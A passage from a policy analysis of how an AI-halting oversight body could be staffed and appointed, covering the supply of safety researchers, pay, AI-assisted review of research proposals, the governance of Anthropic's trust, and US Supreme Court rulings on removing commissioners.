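| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | 2026 |
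| METR | 31 | 2025 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | 2025 |
| FAR.AI | 15 | 2025 |
| David Krueger's university group | 15 | 2025 |
| David Bau's university group | 12 | 2025 |
| Redwood Research | 10 | 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 10 | 2025 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 10 | 2025 |
| MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group | 10 | 2025 |

The 2025 analysis counted 50 technical staff and 25 governance staff at AISI. Either the institute has grown quickly or the website method missed about half its technical staff. If the method also missed half the technical staff elsewhere, the outside pool is much bigger than 530. The American centre looks fragile by comparison. If it had about ten people, the plan to move three senior officials to the White House would remove much of its experience.

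Some of these people have held senior jobs at developers. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The paper on auditing by Brundage and colleagues has 48 authors, none of whom gave a frontier developer as their employer. They include lawyers and policy researchers who couldn't check a safety case alone, but having so many outside authors on one paper suggests that the expertise isn't nearly all inside the companies. One of them, Dean Ball, joined OpenAI six months after the paper came out.

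### Pay and movement

Moves like Ball's worry Karpf, who compared Anthropic's entry-level pay of around $400,000 with an evaluator's pay of a fifth of that. The gap is probably smaller for senior people. The main US federal pay scale tops out at a little under $200,000, so an expert who took a government post for four years would give up roughly $800,000, not counting shares. No law caps salaries at nonprofits, but they have no shares to offer.

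Lower pay hasn't stopped the AI Security Institute (AISI) from hiring. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on less than private-sector salaries. In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings* listed eight jobs, at least four of them general invitations to express interest. The short list suggests that AISI doesn't have dozens of posts it can't fill, although a tight budget could also explain it.

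People also move in both directions between the leading companies and outside organisations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Jasmine Wang left AISI for OpenAI in 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI among the places people went after the research centre's training programmes. These examples don't show which flow is larger. New graduates could be making the outside pool bigger even as it loses its most experienced people.

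### From 530 researchers to seven candidates

A rough calculation shows how a pool of 530 people could shrink to a handful. Suppose the United States wants technical experts for full-time seats on a halting body. Only the starting figure comes from a source. All four percentages are guesses, and the ranges show how far off they could plausibly be. The last column gives the final number of candidates when one guess varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

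| Step | Assumed share who pass | People left | Final number across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers outside the big companies | – | 530 | – |
| Skilled and experienced enough to judge a safety case | 20% (10–40%) | 106 | 4–15 |
| No disqualifying ties | 70% (50–90%) | 74 | 5–10 |
| US citizens who could get a security clearance | 40% (25–60%) | 30 | 5–11 |
| Willing to leave their current work | 25% (10–50%) | 7 | 3–15 |

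Seven candidates are too few for five to nine seats. Whoever makes the appointments would want perhaps three candidates per seat, or 15 to 27 in all. The estimated number of candidates ranges from fewer than one, using the most pessimistic value for every guess, to 57, using the most optimistic.

Willingness matters most because it has the widest range, and it is also the easiest factor for a government to change. Skill matters almost as much. The rules on ties get most of the attention but matter least here. Dropping the nationality requirement would raise the result from 7 to about 19, so a body with members from several countries would find experts more easily, if it could solve the problem of access to secrets.

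The calculation wrongly treats the four steps as unrelated. The researchers who are best at finding flaws in a safety case are probably more likely than average to have worked for a developer, to own shares in it and to have a job they don't want to leave, so the estimate of seven is too high.

The starting figure of 106, however, leaves out everyone who doesn't already work on AI safety. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 machine-learning researchers to take its survey. If one in a hundred of them works outside the big companies and could judge a safety case after a few months' preparation, that adds 200 people to the 106, and the final number triples to 21. Specialists in computer security or in testing military equipment would add more. So a shortage of candidates for the board depends a good deal on whether the government insists on people who already work on AI safety.

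### A regulator needs far more people

Staffing a regulator is harder. Applying the same guesses about ties, nationality and willingness to all 530 researchers, without requiring seniority, leaves 37. A regulator might need 300 technical staff, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ten times that.

Even in her plan for a single national project, Hastings-Woodhouse wants an internal audit team, a separate team to monitor risk, and technical teams that report to both, as well as a board. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its models and the software around them. They therefore want continuous monitoring of whatever changes fastest, which takes permanent staff.

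Most of those staff wouldn't need to judge a whole safety case. An engineer can check whether the monitors were running, and a security specialist can check who has access to a model's weights, without judging whether the model is deceptive. Many more engineers and security specialists work in the wider economy than in AI safety. AISI has a hundred-odd technical staff, which suggests that a government can build a team of that size in about three years, though nobody has yet built one three times as large.

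### Ways to find more people

Part-time seats would address the biggest uncertainty, which is how many suitable people would agree to serve. If members could keep a university post and 60 per cent of suitable people agreed, the number of candidates would rise from seven to 18, enough for a board of six with three candidates per seat. But part-time members would still have employers, grants and consulting offers that could create conflicts of interest, and they might be teaching on the day a test result comes in. A contract that lets the body call them away from their other job at a day's notice would help with availability but not with conflicts of interest.

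Raising the salaries of nine board members from $200,000 to $400,000 would cost only $1.8 million a year. Doing the same for 300 staff would cost $60 million, which might draw scrutiny from Congress, though it has already let some financial regulators pay more than the normal federal scale. AISI's experience suggests that pay isn't the only obstacle to recruitment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. A body that could demand access might attract researchers who would otherwise have to join a developer to study the newest systems.

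A secondment lets the body borrow someone for a year or so while their old job stays open, which should make people more willing to come. This works well for staff from a university or METR, but badly for staff from a developer, because they would be inspecting the company they were about to return to. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where no single organisation has all the expertise for an audit, several could form a consortium or subcontract parts of the work. If only two cases a year needed a specialist in biological weapons, a halting body could likewise hire one just for those cases.

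Training takes longer. The 2025 analysis found that the number of technical safety researchers was growing by about 21 per cent a year, which would double it in under four years. But most newcomers are junior, and the field is short of experienced people to supervise them. Some will also go to the companies, as GovAI's alumni did. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialties, which could at least show employers which newcomers can do the work.

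Another approach is to require fewer experts on the board, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. A board of generalists with a strong secretariat would suit a country with seven candidates for nine seats, but it would move the shortage to the staff, where it is worse. It would also bring back the problem of members who can only approve what their staff have decided. Reserving three of the nine seats for technical experts seems a better compromise. With three candidates for each reserved seat, the government would need nine people, which it could find even at the low end of the estimate if the seats are part-time.

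### Should safety staff leave the developers?

The companies themselves are the quickest source of experienced people. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked the companies' safety staff to resign. He argued in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that American companies must stay ahead of China or of one another, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

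His appeal would add few candidates for a halting body. If a tenth of 350 company safety staff left and half of them had the skill to judge a safety case, about 18 people would join the 106 already outside. Even if they passed the tests on ties and nationality as often as everyone else, the number of people left before the last step would rise only from 30 to 35. The newcomers would know the latest systems, which few others do, but they would also have the most recent ties, and a cooling-off period would keep them from voting for a while.

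Qualified people outside the leading companies might not want a seat. Bengio was recruiting for his own nonprofit, LawZero, and for groups like it: "What we and others like us lack is time, and people like you." Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, enough to pay 500 researchers $400,000 each for a year. An oversight body would have to compete for researchers with these nonprofits as well as with the developers.

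The companies would also lose the people most likely to notice a problem early. Bengio acknowledges that staff who stay have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. A halting body depends on such people to report problems and answer its questions honestly. If the most worried tenth left, the body would gain some candidates but lose some of its best sources, so it would probably do better to recruit a few specific people than to encourage many to leave.

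### Can AI fill the gap?

If AI systems could judge safety research as well as experienced people do, a small staff could do the work of a large one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether they can, using 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. (Benton is the researcher who left for METR.) Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had, with strong confidence, scored one at least two points above the other.

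The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite 60 per cent of the time. Other researchers' scores agreed with the favourite an estimated 77 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times in twenty, so Fable 5 only just did better than guessing. None of the other models clearly did, including recent releases such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

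The comparison may be unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Choosing a promising project is also a different task from finding a flaw in a safety case.

The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed about which research was worthwhile. On first impressions, before Baig and colleagues filtered out the unclear cases, they agreed 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent only after discussion, and only where a researcher felt strongly confident. If experienced people disagree this much, a board can't treat safety researchers as interchangeable, and a headcount of "qualified" people overstates how much reliable judgement is available.

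Models do much better when they can test their ideas by experiment. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed a series of experiments on eight research problems, with a separate AI agent writing the models' code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, judged that the AI proposals fell furthest behind on their chance of success.

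AI could make a secretariat much more productive at testing, where staff can check the results, but it can't yet replace the members who decide what the tests mean. Anthropic draws a similar line in its own research. It has automated work on alignment failures that a benchmark can measure, but cites an argument that automating tasks people can't supervise well is dangerous because mistakes would go unnoticed. A halting body has another reason to be careful, because the best models come from the companies it oversees. If it used Claude to judge Anthropic's safety case, it would again be relying on the company to evaluate itself.

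### What would settle the size of the shortage

The willingness figure is the most important guess and the easiest to replace with data. A government could write a job description with the real terms (pay, hours, the sale of shares, the wait before joining a developer), send it to a few hundred researchers, and ask whether they would accept. More people would say yes in a survey than would accept an actual offer, so the answers would give an upper limit. Varying the terms at random would show how much difference part-time seats or another $100,000 in pay would make.

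The skill figure needs to be tested with the same flawed safety cases that could measure bias. That experiment would show how many machine-learning professors and security specialists perform as well as people in AI safety. If many do, most of the shortage disappears.

Headcounts would be more useful if developers and institutes published them each year using the same definition of safety work, and if someone tracked the same few hundred people over time to see who moved where. Some of the best evidence is probably already in the hiring records of AISI, METR and the US testing centre: how many qualified people applied for each post, how many turned down an offer, and which employer they chose instead.

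## Who should choose the members

Whoever chooses among the qualified candidates can pack the body with allies or leave it without enough members to act.

The effect of an empty seat depends on the voting rule. Suppose a five-member board needs three votes to halt a project, and each member has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous one. With every seat filled, the board halts 84 per cent of dangerous projects. If two seats are empty and the board still needs three votes, all three remaining members must agree, and the board halts 34 per cent. With three seats empty, it can't halt any project.

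Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, where work continues only if four of five members approve, the same two vacancies would stop all work, because the three remaining members could not provide four approvals. A president who wanted fast progress in AI would therefore hurry to fill those seats, but would benefit from vacancies on a board that needs votes to halt work.

### A president and a senate

The US president nominates, and the Senate confirms, every member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Each body has five members who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If nobody leaves early, a new president needs about two and a half years to replace a majority of the commission.

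The party limit doesn't guarantee a mixed board. Both bodies allow at most three members from one party, and three members are also enough for a quorum. A president with a friendly Senate could fill three seats with party allies, leave the other two empty and have a lawful one-party board. Party is also a poor guide to what someone thinks about AI, since both of the main bills on halting AI systems have sponsors from each party.

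The law requires expertise only of the safety board's members, and since 2019 it has called for the National Academy of Sciences to keep a list of people who qualify. The president may ignore the list. Congress probably couldn't make it binding, because the Constitution lets the president choose whom to nominate for senior federal posts.

None of this kept the safety board staffed. It lost its quorum in February 2025 when Joyce Connery retired (Exchange Monitor, *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*). That August it had two members, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The term of the acting chair, Thomas Summers, ended on 18 October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (American Nuclear Society, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*). The White House had nominated nobody by then, though Summers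 had heard that it was vetting two people (Exchange Monitor, *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*).

Summers had to leave because of a badly drafted safeguard. Since 2019, members have been able to stay past the end of a term only if their departure would leave the board without a quorum. The rule would have kept a third member in place, but by October the board had already lost its quorum, so Summers could not stay and the board shrank from two members to one. Letting every member stay until a successor arrives would be safer, but a president who likes a member could then keep them on for years by never nominating anyone else.

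Without a quorum, the safety board can't issue formal recommendations, impose reporting requirements or hold hearings, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. Its roughly 110 staff can still inspect sites, but The Spokesman-Review quoted a warning that the Energy Department and its contractors could take safety less seriously, because the board relies on "the power of persuasion".

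The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nearly lost its quorum too. A dismissal in June 2025 and a resignation that summer left it with three members, the minimum for a quorum, and the Senate didn't confirm a replacement until December. Still, the commission kept working, unlike the safety board. One likely reason is that the administration wanted new reactors, and a company can't build one without the commission's licence. The safety board can only slow the government's own nuclear work, so few powerful people miss it. Two agencies are thin evidence, but they fit the idea that a body stays staffed when the people it oversees need its approval.

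### Seats reserved by category

In 2024 California's legislature tried to settle the membership of an AI body in the law itself. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have created a Board of Frontier Models with nine members:

| Appointed by | Seats |
|---|---|
| Governor, with the state senate's consent | One each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
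| Speaker of the Assembly | Two academics with expertise in AI |
| Senate Rules Committee | Two members of any background |

The board would have approved state regulations on matters such as which models the law covered and how auditors should check them. But only a court could have stopped a developer, at the request of the attorney general.

People still disagreed about the board's design. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have placed a new Frontier Model Division under the board. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the division because it didn't want a new agency writing detailed rules while the science was so young. In August 2024, legislators dropped it and expanded the board from five seats to nine. The four added seats let them assign places for specific dangers, such as biological weapons, as well as for interest groups.

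The bill set aside a seat for the open-source community, which included some of its loudest critics. People who publish models for anyone to download feared being held liable for how others used them, and they had reason to want a say in which models the bill covered. The industry seat is harder to defend. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, which would have ruled out nearly everyone at a frontier developer. A governor might have filled the seat with someone from a small start-up who had never trained a large model.

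Reserved seats stop an appointing official from leaving out a whole field, but the official can still choose the most agreeable person in it. AI safety specialists differ so widely in their estimates of the risk that "an expert in artificial intelligence safety" could be someone who would vote to halt almost anything or almost nothing. The governor would also have chosen five of the nine members, a majority. The senate's consent and the four seats filled by legislative leaders would have been a modest check, because one party holds the state's governorship and both legislative chambers.

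Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. He did not object to who would sit on the board. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, has no such board, so nobody knows whether a governor would have filled the seats promptly.

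### Members who choose their successors

A body that fills its own vacancies doesn't have to wait for a politician to appoint members. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the company, describes five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and who elect and remove some of its directors. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of an appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms.

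Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees as of 21 October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment Anthropic announced that day

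The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. It is awkward for an independent overseer to move straight into the senior management of the company he oversaw. Stubbs's tie to Anthropic is much weaker. He advised a Harvard faculty on AI until shortly before his appointment and had helped it get access to Anthropic's model Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

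The membership has also shifted away from AI safety. The first five trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, who had both worked on AI risk. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career of it, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can still appoint a safety specialist to the empty seat.

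The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by a writer called loops, identifies three of them as Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break most ties. So for more than four months the trust lacked the majority it exists to provide, and only the trustees could have fixed this. There is no public sign that the board split along these lines in that time.

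The trust still picks four directors, but the share listing in November changed who picks the other three. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. Now a special share gives Anthropic's seven founders, acting together, 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which decides those three seats.

It also became easier to see how far the trust depends on the founders. An earlier critique, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust and that the details were secret. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can now overrule it if the employees agree, and the trust will take control only once enough founders have left. Because the trust elects most of the board, stock exchange rules also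 excuse Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The company has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The trust can halt development only indirectly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a training run, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace up to four of them with people who would order management to stop. Replacing directors might take days if the trustees had candidates ready, and months if they searched as slowly as they did for Kreps's successor.

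Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and reports that the trust can block important decisions, though this may be the same indirect power. According to loops, Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that its directors can vote against them. The trust's rules would settle the matter, but Anthropic had not disclosed them when the article appeared in late October.

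It isn't clear that a decision about a dangerous release would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a decision (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

A board can have the formal right to choose its own members and still lose control of the choice, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did in November 2023. After it fired Sam Altman, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave unless the directors brought him back and resigned. The staff also wanted new independent directors and suggested two by name (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Within days, one of the two, Bret Taylor, was chairing the new board.

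### Appointment by one official, from industry

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on using AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The members included Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, along with the heads of Delta Air Lines and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, according to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*. Thirteen of the 22 members ran companies. The rest were mostly civil rights advocates, academics and elected officials. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, chaired the board.

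There is a case for a board like this if it only advises. Executives know what their companies can do and can commit to it on the spot. In November 2024 the board helped produce a voluntary framework on who should be responsible for what when AI runs infrastructure, and it is useful to write such advice with the people who are expected to follow it.

The same membership would not work on a halting body, because the best-informed members would have to withdraw from every important case. In a case about OpenAI, Altman would have to withdraw. So would Nadella, whose company owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Huang, whose company sells it chips. Pichai and Dario Amodei, who was also a member, would have to withdraw because they run competitors.

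The board lasted about nine months. It was set up under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The department ended all memberships of its advisory committees the same week. One official had filled the board's 22 seats within six months of the order without needing a legislature's approval, which also made the members easy to remove.

### Nominating commissions and split appointments

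The routes fail in different places:

| Route | Who could pack the body | Who could leave it empty | Time to fill seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and Senate | A president with a friendly Senate | Either of them | Nearly six months at the nuclear commission in 2025; over eight months with no nominee at the safety board |
| California's reserved seats | The governor, with the state senate's consent | The governor, for five of nine seats | Never tried |
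| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, in consultation with the company | The trustees | At least two months for a trustee and four for a director |
| Homeland Security board | The secretary | The secretary or a new president | Six months for all 22 |

An independent nominating commission can prevent both packing and long vacancies if the law lets it fill a seat when the appointing official doesn't. Missouri has chosen its senior judges this way since 1940. A seven-member commission, made up of a judge, three lawyers elected by other lawyers and three lay people appointed by the governor, sends the governor three names for each vacancy. If the governor hasn't picked one within 60 days, the commission does. The governor therefore can't appoint anyone who isn't on the list or keep a seat empty by refusing to choose.

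If a commission nominates the members, people will argue instead about who sits on the commission. Critics in Missouri complain that the state's judicial nominating commission gives lawyers too much influence over who becomes a judge. An AI version would be harder to set up, because AI researchers have no licensing body whose members could vote for commissioners. If everyone who had published on machine learning could vote, the result might depend on how many of them worked for developers. National academies could name the specialists instead, although they would tend to favour distinguished professors over people who test models for a living.

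Split appointment gives several institutions a few seats each to fill. If three institutions each chose three members of a nine-member body, no institution's appointees could form a five-vote majority on their own, and if one institution refused to appoint anybody, the other six members could carry on. This works only if the institutions are separate, which they wouldn't have been in California. Each institution might also appoint advocates for its own side, which Sullivan wanted to avoid in Cambridge.

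Neither remedy would work unchanged for a US federal body. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that leaders of Congress couldn't appoint members of the Federal Election Commission, because those members enforced the law. A body that could order a company to stop training would surely be enforcing the law too. For the same reason, a commission probably couldn't make the appointment itself when a president missed a deadline. States, companies and treaty bodies have more freedom in how they appoint members.

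Congress could still copy part of Missouri's method by having a commission publish three names for each vacancy and asking the president to explain any choice from outside the list. It could also let members stay until their successors took office. If frontier training runs above a certain size needed the body's approval, a president who left it empty would block those runs at American companies, which he or she would presumably want to win.

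### What different advocates want, and what could decide it

People tend to favour the selection method that gives their own kind of member the best chance. Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board would in practice be made up of presidential nominees who must pass a test of expertise. The safety board shows that such a test can keep out the unqualified without bringing in anyone qualified. Sunstein's commission and Rasser's security agency would presumably also depend on the president and the Senate. Rosenbacke and colleagues reserve seats by profession, as California did.

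Fan and Nguyen would change corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. But the committee's members would still be directors, whom founders and investors usually choose. Anthropic has gone further by letting its trust choose most of the board. People who want ordinary citizens on the body can choose them by lot, so that no one has to appoint them. Supporters of an international body mostly leave the choice to governments.

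Some of the disagreement is about checkable facts. American federal and state agencies have filled thousands of board seats under different rules, so a researcher could compare how long seats stayed empty depending on whether members may stay past their terms, whether there is a deadline, and whether companies need the agency's approval. If the need for approval mattered most, as it appears to have at the two nuclear bodies, the voting rule would deserve more attention than the appointment route.

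Packing is harder to measure, because members may simply agree with the official who appointed them. One test is how often they vote against that official's known wishes, especially in cases the official cared about.

A government could also test which route finds the most capable people. It could ask a national academy, a legislative committee and a panel of existing AI overseers to shortlist twenty people each, then test everyone listed with the same flawed safety cases that could measure bias from financial ties. If the lists did equally well, the government could choose a route based only on how well it prevents vacancies and packing.

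Nobody has reported a case in which directors elected by Anthropic's trust stopped a model that the founders wanted to train or release. A single well-documented case would be better evidence about the trust than any survey.

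## Whether members can be protected from dismissal

An official who can't pack a body through appointments may still be able to control it by firing members whose votes he or she dislikes. A halt costs a developer a great deal of money and may infuriate a president who thinks the country is in a race, so members who vote for one have more reason than most regulators to fear dismissal.

Fear of dismissal can do damage even if nobody is fired. In the nine-member body that needs five votes for a halt, each member has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous project. If fear makes members vote against a halt one time in ten when they would otherwise have supported it, the body stops 79 per cent of dangerous projects instead of 90 per cent.

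The objection to protecting members from dismissal is that nobody can hold them to account. Rogers (2026), in *The executive branch needs an executive*, argues that voters can fire a president but not a commissioner. Suppose frontier AI work can continue only if four members of a five-member board approve. Two members who decided that no frontier model could ever be safe could then stop the whole industry until their terms ended.

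The usual compromise is for-cause protection, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. Those two members would keep their jobs under it, because being wrong isn't misconduct. But a legislature could overturn their decision or change the level of risk it allows, which would fix the mistake without making other members fear for their jobs.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter

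For about ninety years, Congress had the power to protect members of federal commissions from dismissal. The Supreme Court took most of that power away in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026.

The case came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and the law let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, and Trump fired the other two Democrats in March. One was Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018. He accused neither of misconduct and said only that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

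Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the same agency. In that case the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that President Franklin Roosevelt could not fire a commissioner over policy. It reasoned that the FTC worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so its members weren't using the president's power.

In 2026 six justices disagreed and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who can't carry out the laws alone and so must be free to fire the people who help. He argued that this lets voters know whom to blame. An agency uses executive power, he wrote, when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The FTC did so by making binding rules, by investigating companies and ruling on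 their cases itself, and by taking companies to court.

Roberts also argued that agencies free of the president's control tend to become more obedient to Congress rather than independent of politics. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that nothing in the Constitution's text gives a president an unlimited power to dismiss, and that Congress and presidents had been creating protected commissions since 1887. Her most important point for a halting body is that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A limit on how many members may come from one party achieves little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. A president could even fire everyone except the chair.

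Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. He wrote that a company that has fallen out with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency but then face a new rule or prosecution from another. A federal halting body would add to the powers that a president could use this way.

### Would a halt count as executive power?

No court has ruled on this, but a halt would very probably count. The body would be applying an act of Congress to a private company, ordering it to stop training and presumably fining it if it refused. Roberts mentioned the FTC's ability to make a company obey an order, under threat of fines, before the case reaches a court, and an order to stop a training run seems no different.

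The ruling leaves Congress more freedom to protect the members of bodies that only investigate and report. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own work. One example is the GAO, an audit office whose head the president can't fire. Congress could put a protected panel of experts there to review safety cases and publish its conclusions, and leave the decision to halt to an official whom the president can dismiss. The president could still prevent a halt, but only after the experts had publicly called the project dangerous.

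A judge could also issue the order, as in the draft Great American AI Act, since presidents can't fire federal judges. But Roberts also classed the decision to sue as an executive power, so the president would control who brought the case. The majority left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal.

If Congress wrote for-cause protection into an AI law anyway and let the courts decide whether it was valid, a halted developer could argue that the halt was invalid because of how Congress had structured the body. The law firm Paul Weiss expects companies to make this argument against agencies' past actions. The Court could also remove the protection and leave the body in place, as it did with agencies in earlier cases. The president would then control a powerful body that Congress had meant to be independent.

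The ruling may also apply to the body's staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, called some of its language "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If staff lose those protections, a career tester could be dismissed almost as easily as a political appointee.

### The Federal Reserve exception

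The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a different Supreme Court majority ruled 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook could stay at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025, accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. Her term runs until 2038. The Court ruled for her because Trump had not told her what the evidence was or given her a proper chance to respond.

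Roberts wrote that a real "cause" for dismissal must show that a member is unfit for the job. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and the member would know it when deciding how to vote. He distinguished the Federal Reserve from the FTC on the ground that the Fed follows in the tradition of the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, which the founders had kept free of presidential control.

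There is a decent argument for treating an AI body like a central bank. Countries make central banks independent because politicians are tempted by a boom now even if it causes inflation later. Politicians could be similarly tempted to allow a risky training run that promises a quick lead. Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy.

But the majority relied on a tradition going back to 1791, and AI regulators have no such tradition. Congress couldn't easily get around this by having the Federal Reserve oversee AI, because a footnote says the ruling doesn't cover new powers "attenuated from monetary policy". So an AI body would almost certainly fall outside the exception unless the Court changed its mind.

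Even the exception gives Cook limited security. She has kept her seat for more than fifteen months, but has had to fight for it throughout. In August 2026 the White House told her that Trump was again considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reported that the administration has set a hearing for 14 December and that her lawyer says she won't attend as things stand.

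### How much time staggered terms buy

Staggered terms end in different years, so a new president can't replace everyone at once. How long they delay a takeover depends on the number of seats and how often one comes free. The figures in the table apply if nobody leaves early and the president starts with no allies on the body.

| Arrangement | When the president's appointees reach a majority |
|---|---|
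| Five seats, one expiring each year | Third year |
| Seven seats, one expiring each year | Fourth year |
| Nine seats, one expiring each year | Fifth year, after the next election |
| Seven seats, one expiring every two years, as at the Federal Reserve | Eighth year |
| Any number of seats, with dismissal at will | At once |

The delay is usually shorter, because most presidents inherit some allies. Suppose a five-member body has three members from the outgoing president's party and two from the new president's. The new president needs only one of the three opposing seats to become vacant. If seats expire in random order, the chance of this is 60 per cent in the first year and 90 per cent by the end of the second.

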